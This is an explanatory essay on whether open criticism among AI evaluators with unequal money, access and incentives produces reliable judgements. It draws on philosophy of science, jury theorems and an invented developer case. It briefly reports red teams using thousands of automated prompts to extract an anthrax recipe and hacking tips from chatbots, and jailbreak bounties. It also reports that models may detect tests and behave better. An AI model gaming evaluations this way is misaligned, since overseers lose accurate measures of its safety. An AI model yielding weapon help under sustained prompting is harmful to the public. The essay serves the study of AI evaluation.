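# Can open criticism among independent evaluators of AI systems produce reliable judgements when their incentives are unequal?

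## What is judged, who judges it, and what each evaluator stands to gain

Developers, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, make claims about them, such as that a model writes sound code or refuses to help anyone build a weapon. An evaluation tests whether such a claim is true. Developers run many evaluations themselves. Evaluations also come from firms and non-profits that developers invite in, government institutes, university researchers, and people whom nobody invited. Nearly all of these evaluators have something to gain or lose from the result, and they differ enormously in how much money they have and what they get to see.

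The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a group can reach objective conclusions even if none of its members is objective, as long as they criticise one another freely. Whether that works for evaluating AI depends a good deal on who the members are and what they are judging.

### What an evaluation can show

In a typical evaluation, someone gives a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. A 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, sorts evaluations by purpose. Some measure capability, such as how well a model can hack. Others look for harmful behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for, and others examine the company's safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the separate term "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much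 computing power went into training a model. An auditor checks a system or a company's practices against a stated standard. A red team searches for failures by attacking or provoking the system.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government. After a chatbot declined to list the ingredients for making anthrax, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

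A critic and a developer can interpret the same six-hour result differently. The critic can say that the safeguards failed, while the developer can answer that specialists with custom tools took most of a working day and that an ordinary criminal would have given up. A red team that finds nothing leaves similar room for disagreement, since it has shown only that its members found nothing in the time they had.

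Test scores can mislead in two ways. The questions may have leaked into the model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory (contamination), or the test may not measure the ability it is named for. Brundage and colleagues list both as known weaknesses of current benchmarks, the standard question sets on which evaluators compare models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to a stated version of the system, with stated tools, users and uses. A new version needs to be checked again, and a model that is fine for drafting emails may still need independent scrutiny before an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

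Several researchers also raised a newer worry with NPR, that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. If a model did this well, its developer and its harshest critic could both judge it too favourably.

All this leaves room for judgement, which is mostly where an evaluator's interests affect the findings. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can do so without inventing data, by choosing an easier test, describing six hours as "substantial resistance", or placing an unfavourable result late in the report.

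### The evaluators and their stakes

A *commissioned evaluator* is an outsider, paid or unpaid, whom the developer selects and gives access. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company with access close to that of its staff. An *uninvited critic* has neither permission nor privileged access. The losses in the table follow from each party's position, but a particular evaluator may well resist the incentive to avoid them.

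| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | What it may publish | What it loses by an unfavourable finding | What it loses by a favourable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own testers | The developer | Nearly everything, before release | What the company approves | A release date; goodwill of colleagues | Little at first; reputation if harm follows |
| Commissioned evaluator, including a paid auditor | The developer, donors or both | Early access on agreed terms | Often its own report, minus confidential matter | Perhaps the next invitation | Credibility if the system fails later |
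| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the contract | Close to that of staff | What the contract allows | Future work; friendships inside the company | Credibility if the system fails later |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Early access, by voluntary agreement | Part of its findings; agencies and developers see more | The developer's cooperation | Public trust if it missed a danger |
| University researcher | Universities, grants, sometimes developers' free credits | Mostly that of a customer | Almost anything | Perhaps an account or credits | A more noticeable paper |
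| Red-teamer working for a bounty | The developer, per fault found | Admission by application | Nothing that a non-disclosure agreement covers | Nothing; the fault earns the reward | The reward |
| Rival company | Itself | That of a customer, or by mutual agreement | Almost anything, at some legal risk | Little; the finding may help sales | A selling point |
| Uninvited critic | Readers, donors, an employer or nobody | That of a customer | Almost anything, at some legal risk | Perhaps an account; perhaps a lawsuit | Attention |

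The conflict of interest is clearest among the developer's own testers. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine, or to sign off early, so that a release stays on schedule. Outsiders escape that pressure but usually see far less, because most get only the access any customer has. Those who get more negotiate individual contracts, which are usually confidential.

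A commissioned evaluator can lose more than money. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, relies mainly on donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it large amounts of free computing. According to NPR, METR told readers of one report that this computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It also holds developers' confidential information. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover relations with the companies as well as access to their models. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks some companies to cover its costs but never lets payment depend on the result. A developer may have SecureBio remove confidential business information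 from a report, but not unfavourable findings.

Embedded evaluation is newer, and its first prominent case has an apparent conflict of interest. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply evaluators with employee-like access. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a separate partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Anthropic's model Claude to bring it to business customers. A harsh report on Claude would therefore criticise a product that another part of Accenture promotes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hope of future work and closeness to the developer's staff might also lead an embedded evaluator to soften its findings.

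Government institutes need developers' cooperation, though not their money. The New York Times reports that the British institute has no regulatory power and shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office that tests these models is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government.

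The incentives described so far favour leniency, but other evaluators gain from finding fault. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats its safeguards across a fixed biology challenge. Someone who spends a month on the problem and concludes that the safeguards are excellent gets nothing. Commentators whose readers come for exposures and campaign groups that raise money on alarm have a similar incentive. Rivals can gain commercially. *IBIB* (2026), a ranking of eleven commercial AI systems, comes entirely from employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems in competition with several of the ranked companies. They disclose this interest, which helps the reader but does not remove the incentive to find fault with competitors.

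Someone with a stake in the result can still be right. If they report that a prompt defeats a safeguard, anyone with access to the system can try it. It is much harder to check that *no* prompt defeats the safeguard, which is roughly the claim a developer wants an evaluator to support. Even when a prompt works, it may be unclear how much that matters, and the person who found the fault has as much reason to exaggerate its importance as the developer has to play it down.

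### Open criticism, collective judgement and reliability

*Open criticism* consists of published claims that others may test and dispute in public, with an expectation of reply. Much useful testing does not meet this definition. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, for example, a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, response, finding and communication. The developer can learn of any faults testers find and fix them, but the findings do not inform public debate.

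The *collective judgement* is the conclusion that a reader would draw from all the published evaluations and replies together. No one has to vote on it or write it down. It matters because most people who depend on AI systems have little else to go on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes customers as people who cannot assess a model's abilities directly and use published scores as a substitute. Regulators are not much better placed, since they work from leaderboards, reports, audits and news. Anything unpublished cannot enter the collective judgement, which creates the danger of *selective reporting*, in which a party publishes the true results that suit it and withholds the rest. Readers can then come away with a false picture even if every sentence in the record is accurate.

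A judgement is *reliable* if it is usually correct, and quickly corrected when wrong. Agreement among evaluators does not guarantee that a judgement is correct, because they can all miss the same danger or raise the same false alarm. Correction has to be unusually fast in this field because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If a debate takes two years to reach the right answer, the product in question may no longer be in use.

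### Two meanings of independence

People who call an evaluator independent usually mean *organisational independence*, which is freedom from the developer's money, control and favour. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) widens this to include freedom from whoever supplies the computers and other resources that testing requires. *Error independence* means instead that one evaluator's mistake does not make another's more likely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, comes close to this second sense when it says that outside assessments add "methodological independence".

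An evaluator can be financially independent of developers without using methods that are independent of other evaluators', and vice versa. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a tool for running evaluations. Suppose that the institute and two universities, none of which takes money from developers, all test a model with Inspect, and that a fault in the scoring code counts partial answers as refusals. All three would report that the model refuses dangerous requests. The reader would have, in effect, one measurement, because all three results depend on the same faulty code.

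SecureBio, by contrast, is not fully independent as an organisation, because it depends on developers for early access and sometimes for its costs. But it keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with no one outside the organisation. If a developer got a good result because its model had already seen the questions, testing the model on SecureBio's private tasks would avoid that error. Other errors could still affect both results, most obviously if the model recognises that it is being tested.

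The two properties also affect each other. Evaluators who all hope for the same developer's next contract may be biased in the same direction, and so make the same errors, even if they never consult one another.

### Reward, resources and retaliation

"Unequal incentives" can mean several things, which call for different remedies. One is inequality of *reward*, a difference in what parties gain if the public reaches a particular conclusion. Other parties can rarely gain as much as those on the developer's side. Few evaluators will ever have to give up as large a potential gain as Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, did. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's value was about $4 billion in early 2023 and could soon reach $900 billion.

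Evaluators would have unequal *resources and access* even if all of them had perfect motives. The British institute has £66 million a year, and the American one has about $10 million for 2026. The British institute pays at most £145,000 below its senior leadership, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it too must hire people whom the developers want, because it has to follow the developers' increasingly complex safety arguments. But evaluators more often lack permission, time, or control over the test than money. The model use behind the whole *IBIB* ranking cost $245.99. Adan and colleagues found that in a 2025 exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models, and they lacked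 the means to check the result.

The remaining inequality is exposure to retaliation. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access and facing legal threats, while a developer risks its reputation but cannot have its account closed by a critic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals for "safe harbours", agreements that would shield good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and account suspensions. Evaluators become cautious well before anyone sues. For example, *IBIB* withholds the name of one upstream provider and will not disclose it without written permission.

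These inequalities do not always coincide, and correcting one can leave others in place. A red-teamer on a bounty programme has a strong financial motive and little to fear, while a university researcher may have no money at stake and a great deal to fear. A safe harbour would protect the researcher but would not give access to unreleased models. A grant would pay for tests, but the developer could still forbid them.

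### An invented case: Larkfield and Heron

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, wants to release a model called Heron. Larkfield says Heron is safe to release, meaning that its safeguards will stop a person without scientific training from getting useful help with a biological weapon. Five evaluators examine the claim and disagree with one another.

The commissioned evaluator has five working days, and Larkfield covers its costs. Because time is short, it runs a well-known public set of questions, finds that Heron refuses nearly all of them, and agrees with Larkfield. The embedded evaluator spends two months in the company's offices and also agrees, but has one reservation about a safeguard that engineers patched in a hurry. Larkfield calls the detail confidential, and the evaluator leaves it out of the public report. A university group buys ordinary access, runs the same questions as the commissioned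 evaluator, and agrees too.

The government institute's red team gets through Heron's safeguards in nine hours. The institute sends Larkfield the method and publishes two paragraphs saying that experts can defeat the safeguards and that release should wait. The uninvited critic, who makes her living from a newsletter about AI failures, calls Heron unsafe and publishes a transcript in which it answers a forbidden question. Larkfield replies that the answer contains a mistake that would ruin the experiment, and closes her account.

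A reader who simply counts the evaluators finds three in favour of release and two against. However, two of the three asked Heron the same questions, and the third omitted its only doubt. The institute's attackers were experts, while Larkfield's claim concerns amateurs, but an amateur can copy an expert's prompt once it becomes public. The critic can no longer run the test that would show whether she is right about the transcript. The reader also doesn't know whether Larkfield had first commissioned another evaluator and not disclosed the result.

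## The philosophical argument that criticism makes a group objective

Each of Heron's five evaluators has a stake in the result or a handicap in reaching it, so the reader cannot settle the question by finding an impartial one. Popper thought that scientists were in much the same position and that science worked anyway. He made the case in chapter 23 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and restated it in a 1961 lecture, "The Logic of the Social Sciences". Neither text sets the argument out formally, but it rests on five premises, any of which can fail while the others hold.

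### Popper's premises

Popper starts from the premise that nobody is free of bias. In the lecture, he says that natural scientists are as partisan as other people, and that several outstanding physicists of his day had founded schools that resisted new ideas. He doesn't expect training to remove this bias, and he isn't sure he wants it removed, because he thinks a scientist without passion would achieve nothing. If science is objective, its objectivity must come from something other than the scientists' characters.

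He also assumes that scientists make their claims in public, in a form that others can test. The web page *Popper on scientific objectivity*, which reproduces the central passage of chapter 23, includes his definition of a "public" experience as one that everybody who takes the trouble can repeat. A measurement that a rival can repeat meets this definition, unlike a private conviction.

Popper's argument depends on rivals wanting to test each other's theories. A scientist may be certain that a theory is unassailable, but in Popper's account this only provokes competitors to attack it. He calls the relationship "friendly-hostile". The argument also requires the rivals to have different biases, because if everyone in a field favoured the same theory, few would much want to attack it. Popper does not say this outright, but his references to competing schools suggest that he took it for granted.

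Opposed biases alone would lead to endless argument, so Popper adds that scientists agree to settle their disputes by observation and experiment. This agreement also keeps them from talking past each other.

Finally, criticism needs institutions. The lecture mentions competing journals and publishers, congresses, and a state that tolerates free discussion. Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, adds a duty that is important for evaluators, which is to answer arguments as well as listen to them, at least where one's actions affect others. He thought this duty led to an obligation to support the institutions that protect criticism. Shearmur (2023) argues that Popper's political thought runs into difficulty over institutions.

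Popper's argument gives us reason to expect that a critical community will remove errors over time, but it doesn't guarantee that the community's beliefs are true at any given moment. He says that a researcher's social or ideological background tends to drop out "in the long run", but admits that it always plays a part in the short run. The theme of Popper (1962), *Conjectures and Refutations*, is that we can learn from our mistakes, which requires making them first. The argument also sets no limit on how long removing an error takes. A physicist can perhaps wait thirty years, but an audit of an AI system can go out of date within weeks. A community of evaluators could therefore satisfy every one of Popper's premises and still not be reliable in the sense that a customer needs.

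Popper told a story against the idea that detachment makes a judge objective. At a four-day conference, an anthropologist sat silent while the others argued, then explained that he had been studying how they tried to dominate one another. When Popper asked whether he had any comment on the arguments themselves, he replied that he had been too busy observing to follow them in detail, and that getting involved would have endangered his objectivity. Someone who reads AI evaluations can make the same mistake by working out who paid whom without examining the tests themselves. Larkfield covered an evaluator's costs, which is a good reason to look hard at the evaluator's test but doesn't show that the test was bad.

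John Stuart Mill gave criticism this role before Popper did. He argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because human faculties are fallible, people can be confident in their opinions only if opponents have been free to attack them. He thought that criticism helps even people who are right, since they otherwise forget their reasons, and that an opponent often holds a part of the truth that they lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) contrasts Mill, who expected criticism to improve opinions, with Popper, who expected it to eliminate false ones. In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science. Like Popper, he thought that scientists are distinguished by how their institutions control their motives, rather than by having especially pure motives.

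### Repetition, motive and the arbiter

Few philosophers now dispute Popper's premise that individual scientists are biased, but his other premises are more contested, beginning with the idea that anyone can repeat a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists repeat only some results and take many on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig observed that no participant in a large physics experiment understands all the evidence for the result, because each specialist relies on the others. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, thought this reliance was safe enough because scientists who cheat lose the reputation on which their grants and jobs depend. But that threat deters cheating only if someone is likely to check the work, and to do so soon. Andrew Wakefield published his claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in 1998, and debunking it took twelve years.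 John Ioannidis and colleagues found that replication attempts are infrequent and that contradicted results persist in the literature.

Popper's phrase "everybody who takes the trouble" implies that criticism requires only effort. Evaluators of AI systems also need access, which a developer can refuse or, as Heron's critic found, withdraw.

Evaluators may also lack the motive that Popper relied on, which is that scientists gain by showing that a competitor is wrong. Two commissioned evaluators who hope the same developer will invite them again are competing for that developer's approval instead. Either might spot a serious flaw in the other's lenient report and see nothing to gain by making the flaw public.

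The premise that there is an arbiter is the hardest to defend. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the reason in 1906. Scientists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they derive each prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else. If the prediction fails, any of these may be at fault. Popper's own account of logic in the lecture allows for this. He says that when a valid inference leads to a false conclusion, "at least one of the premisses" is false, but logic does not determine which.

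Consider a red team that attacks Heron for five days and finds nothing. Its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Heron's safeguards have a serious weakness.
2. This team has the skill and the tools to find such a weakness.
3. Five days are enough.
4. The version under test is the one that customers will get.
5. Heron behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use.
6. Therefore the team will find the weakness.

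The team did not find one, so at least one of the first five statements is false. Larkfield will say the false one is the statement about weak safeguards. A critic will blame the team's lack of skill or the five-day limit, or suspect that the model noticed it was being tested. All of these responses are logically consistent with the result. When a red team does get through, the roles reverse and the developer blames the test.

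Testing is still useful, because people can check the extra assumptions separately. Toxicologists routinely do this, and *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) uses an example from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt to show what happens when researchers don't. In research on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen, 90% of the government-funded studies found a link with adverse effects, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, so they were unlikely to find harm whether or not it existed. Critics could call this bias, and not just a different choice of rat, because there was already a standard for choosing test animals. An expert group convened by the US National Toxicology Program had said that researchers should choose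 animals that respond to "positive controls", meaning substances already known to have the effect.

Evaluators could do something similar by planting a known weakness in a copy of Heron and seeing whether the red team finds it. If the team does, a clean result on Heron itself is much harder to blame on the team's lack of skill. But only Larkfield can plant the weakness or permit someone else to. Duhem's problem therefore favours whichever party can test the other side's excuses while leaving its own untested.

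### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, starts from the related difficulty that data alone do not show which hypothesis they support. If Heron refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a test, that is evidence of safety only if people who want help with a weapon would make requests roughly like those in the test. Investigators use background assumptions like this one to link data to hypotheses, and if they keep asking what justifies each assumption, they eventually reach some for which they have no evidence. Longino argues that only criticism from other people can then check the influence of personal or political preferences.

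Since not just any criticism will do, she sets four conditions that a community has to meet, here in the Stanford Encyclopedia's version:

1. The community provides venues for criticism, such as peer review.
2. Criticism has uptake: over time, the beliefs in the community change in a way that is sensitive to the critical discussion.
3. The standards that govern the discussion are publicly accessible, so that critics and those they criticise can appeal to the same ones.
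4. Members have a "tempered" equality of intellectual authority. Any perspective starts out with a presumption that it can contribute, but those who fail to engage with criticism or respond to it can lose their equal standing.

As Rolin (2021) notes, Longino also thinks a community needs diverse perspectives. This addresses a gap in Popper's argument, which took rival biases for granted. If every evaluator of Heron assumes that attackers write in English, none of them will criticise that assumption, even if they are free to.

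Longino's largest addition to Popper's scheme is the requirement of uptake, which means that a group's beliefs must sometimes change in response to criticism. She does not require anyone to accept every objection. But a developer that hosted a forum, invited every critic and changed nothing would fail the requirement, however much criticism it received.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that what Longino calls objectivity amounts to agreement about standards that belong to a particular context. A community might meet all four conditions and still agree on bad standards. The objection is serious for a general theory of knowledge, but it is weaker where a test can show that the community is wrong. This is sometimes possible in AI evaluation. For example, if a prompt gets a working recipe out of Heron, the recipe works whatever standards the evaluators agree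 on. The objection remains strong for vaguer claims, such as that a company's safety culture is sound, because there may be little to judge them by except agreed standards.

A more practical limitation is that none of the four conditions covers money or access. A university researcher may have as much intellectual authority as the developer's chief scientist, in that people will listen to both, but be unable to produce the evidence that would make the researcher's views worth hearing.

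### Putting ambition and bias to use

Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher of science, argued in 1993 that a group can not only survive its members' bad motives but do better work because of them. If every scientist pursued the method that looked most promising, nobody would try the others, and the group would miss whatever only those could find. Scientists who want credit have a reason to try less popular methods, because credit is easier to win where fewer people share it.

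A simplified calculation shows how self-interest can improve a group's chance of finding a flaw. Suppose that Heron has a flaw and ten testers are looking for it. A familiar attack will expose the flaw with probability 0.8, and an unusual attack will do so with probability 0.3, however many testers use each one. If all ten choose the familiar attack, the group's chance of exposing the flaw is 80%. Suppose also that each successful attack earns a fixed prize, split equally among the testers who used it. Each of the ten can then expect 8% of a prize, but a tester who switched to the unusual attack alone could expect 30%. Testers will switch until about seven are using the familiar attack and three the unusual one, at which point nobody gains by switching. If the two attacks succeed or fail independently, the group's chance of exposing the flaw rises from 80% to 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 86%.

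The result depends on what earns the prize. Suppose instead that a developer pays for each clean report. A tester then does best with the attack that is least likely to work, so all ten choose the unfashionable one, and the chance of exposing the flaw falls to 30%, even though the testers are as greedy as before. Biddle and Leuschner stress that Kitcher's argument has a similar condition, that impure motives help only when people combine them with the aim of finding the truth. People who want credit for a discovery have to make one, in a way that people who want the next contract do not.

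Kitcher's model is open to doubt even where the rewards are right. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected that real scientists don't know enough about each other's work to make the calculation it requires. Evaluators probably know even less, because they do so much of their work under confidential contracts.

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher of science, makes the related claim about bias that a community can be rational even when its members, by the usual standards, are not. She uses the neutral term "decision vectors" for everything that pushes a person towards a theory, including ideology, ambition and which data happened to be at hand. A scientist who clings to an unpopular theory keeps in view the facts that only that theory explains, and the community would be wrong to drop the theory while no other explains them. Eigi (2016), in *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question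 for Philosophy of Science*, points out that this has consequences for how societies plan and fund research, which they now do as though rationality belonged to individuals.

Solomon's account requires an appropriate distribution of biases across the community, which is hard to achieve. Biases could balance if developers' staff leaned towards leniency, newsletter writers leaned towards alarm, and the two groups had similar weight. But nothing in the market for evaluations tends to produce that balance. Money pushes many evaluators in the same direction, and the mathematics of pooled votes and computer models of industry-funded science both suggest that adding more evaluators of the same kind does little to correct the shared bias.

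### When criticism does harm

While the danger discussed so far is too little criticism, Biddle and Leuschner argue that some criticism obstructs knowledge. Their main case is climate science.

In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows northern temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century after a long period with little change. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, criticised it in 2003, but according to Biddle and Leuschner they used an incorrect version of the data. In 2005 they argued that the statistical method had produced the graph's shape. Mann replied that their own procedure had discarded a real pattern as noise, and a later study by other researchers confirmed this.

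The dispute continued past the point where Popper's scheme would have ended it, after an objection, a reply and a check. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an article sympathetic to McIntyre, and Joe Barton, a congressman who supported the fossil fuel industry, cited it in letters demanding Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to hire lawyers. A review by the National Academy of Sciences largely vindicated the graph, but Barton commissioned a separate report from a statistician, which repeated the original objections, and then held hearings on it. Biddle and Leuschner identify two kinds of damage. Scientists spend time answering objections they have already answered, and others may become afraid to state conclusions as strongly as the evidence allows. They admit that the effect of fear is hard to establish, though some climate scientists have said they soften claims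 to avoid attack. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that such criticism can harm people's character as well as their work, because it creates conditions in which those exposed to it develop intellectual vices.

It is hard to say what distinguishes this from healthy dissent. Biddle and Leuschner consider an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the main international climate report. Scientists ordinarily want particular results, so the institute's wanting one does not set its offer apart. Nor does its economic motive, since Kitcher showed that such motives can be useful. A purely economic motive, with no interest in truth, would be a problem, but outsiders can rarely prove that someone has one.

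Biddle and Leuschner therefore look at the research and its consequences instead of the motive. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks established standards; it protects producers against false alarms by exposing the public to more missed dangers; and the two kinds of error hurt largely different people. The bisphenol A studies seem to meet all four. They present these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and only for societies like the present one, in which industry can effectively spread its preferred research.

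*On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) replies that hidden agendas and severe consequences make harmful dissent more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It instead identifies skewed science and effective public dissemination as the essential ingredients. This seems the more useful diagnosis for AI evaluation, since a misleading benchmark score does little harm on an obscure website but may do a lot in a launch announcement that millions of people read.

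Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed, and that campaigns against dissenters can make matters worse. They would rather have scientists work on deserving the public's trust. In AI, a developer with a large legal department could use such criteria to justify ignoring its critics. But critics could face a long delay if they had to wait for the whole industry to become trustworthy.

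Longino could reply without requiring anyone to judge motives. Her account tempers equal authority, so people who repeat an objection without addressing the answers others have given lose their claim to a hearing. This rule would have ended the attacks on the hockey stick fairly early, and something like it did end them among climate scientists. But the rule is hard to enforce outside journals. Editors can stop publishing a critic who never responds, but they can't stop a newspaper or a congressional committee from giving that critic a hearing. The experts reached a sound judgement but many members of the public did not, and the reader's judgement is the one that matters in AI evaluation.

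### The conditions applied to Heron

Larkfield's evaluators had venues of a kind, since all five published something. But confidentiality prevented the embedded evaluator from publishing its doubt, and the institute shared its method only with Larkfield. Unequal access threatens this condition because whoever grants access can attach terms to it.

Unequal rewards do the most damage to uptake. Larkfield gains a great deal from releasing Heron on time and, as far as outsiders can see, loses nothing by ignoring the institute's two paragraphs. It did respond to the critic's transcript, and its answer may be correct. The critic has her own reasons not to change her position, since retractions seldom attract newsletter subscribers.

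Incentives only partly explain the lack of shared standards. Disinterested parties could also talk past each other as Larkfield and the institute did, one discussing amateurs and the other experts. They would resolve the confusion more easily, though, because none of them would gain by choosing a convenient definition of "safe" after seeing the results. Without shared standards, it is also hard to apply Biddle and Leuschner's test to the commissioned evaluator. Its favourable report may well have protected Larkfield while putting the public at risk, and a mistake about biological weapons would be severe, but nobody can show that relying on a well-known set of questions broke an established standard unless one exists. The test also would not identify a false alarm by the critic, because that error would harm the producer.

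Equality of authority suffers most from retaliation. Under Longino's rule, the critic can lose her standing if she fails to answer Larkfield's objection that the recipe contains a mistake. To answer it, she would have to put the question to Heron again, but Larkfield has closed her account. A reader who applied the rule mechanically would count her silence against her even though Larkfield had prevented her from answering.

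## What pooling many judgements can and cannot correct

Someone with no time to follow the dispute over Heron might just count the evaluators on each side, and find three for release and two against. Counting is cruder than the criticism Popper had in mind, because the evaluators don't have to answer each other's objections. But the mathematical case for counting is older than Popper's argument, and its assumptions are explicit enough to show where unequal incentives make the result less reliable.

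### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability, p, and the voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (leaving aside ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right, and it would do best to leave the decision to one person.

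Suppose that five evaluators judge whether a model is safe to release, and that each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 31%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36%
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 17%

The total is 84%, so five mediocre evaluators are collectively quite good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both of Condorcet's conclusions as controversial. Some later theorems derive them from better premises, while others reach rival conclusions, such as that a fairly small group is best or that even an enormous group can be wrong.

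One assumption behind majority voting is that each voter does better than chance on the question at hand. Bias can make this false even when every evaluator seems competent overall. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and evaluators who hope for repeat business recognise a safe model 95% of the time but an unsafe one only 40% of the time. Each evaluator judges 67.5% of models correctly. But a majority of five such evaluators will recognise an unsafe model only 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time, so larger panels miss more unsafe models.

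The theorem also assumes that the group counts every vote, which it can't do if a developer withholds an unfavourable report.

### When evaluators rely on the same source

Independence is probably harder to secure than competence. Suppose the five evaluators work separately on half of all questions, as before. On the other half, they all rely on one source, such as a public set of test questions, which is right 70% of the time. Each evaluator is still right 70% of the time overall. But when they use the shared source, they are all right or all wrong together, so the five do no better than one. The majority is now right about 77% of the time (0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 70%), down from 84%.

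Extra evaluators can improve accuracy only in the half of cases where they work separately. Even if the group were always right in those cases, its overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70%, or 85%.

| Number of evaluators | Majority right, if all are independent | Majority right, if they share a source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% |
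| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 85% |

Sharing a source also makes agreement hard to interpret. If a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a unanimous verdict from five independent evaluators is right almost 99% of the time. In the example with the shared source, a unanimous verdict is right only 74% of the time, because much of the unanimity comes from the source. A verdict of four against one is right 93% of the time, because a split can happen only when the evaluators are not all copying the source.

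Readers could avoid this mistake if the evaluators published their methods. Heron's commissioned evaluator and the university group asked Heron the same questions, and a reader who knows this can treat their two favourable verdicts as little more than one. Publication also lets critics examine the questions themselves, which a vote can't do however many people take part. Discussion among the evaluators may expose a shared error, but it may also spread one person's error to the others, and we can learn how often each happens only from experiments on discussion and AI debate.

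Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, doubt that anyone can easily repair Condorcet's premises. In a working paper also called *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Anything that influences several voters at once makes their errors dependent. A theorist can restore independence by holding that influence fixed. In the example, this could mean considering only the cases in which the shared questions are misleading, but in those cases the evaluators who rely on the questions are no longer right more often than wrong.

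### Averages, correlation and bias

Many evaluations produce a number rather than a verdict, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. Suppose that n evaluators each estimate this number and a reader takes the average. Each estimate contains a bias b, which all the evaluators share, and an individual error, which is zero on average and has variance s². Any two evaluators' individual errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The mean squared error of the average, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is then

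b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The second term comes from adding up the individual errors. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², and averaging divides the total by n².

If r is 0, the second term is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as evaluators join, but if r is positive, the term never falls below rs². The effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), is the number of independent evaluators that would give the same error variance. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.8 for ten evaluators and still slightly below two for a thousand.

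Averaging never removes b, because the first term does not depend on the number of evaluators. Suppose that Heron answers 12% of dangerous requests, but everyone tests it only in English, which makes their estimates 4 percentage points too low on average. If s is 6 points, a lone evaluator has a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 7.2 points. Averaging the estimates of ten independent evaluators reduces this to 4.4 points, while averaging ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 6.0 points. One evaluator who avoided the bias by testing Heron in several languages would be as accurate as the ten correlated evaluators together.

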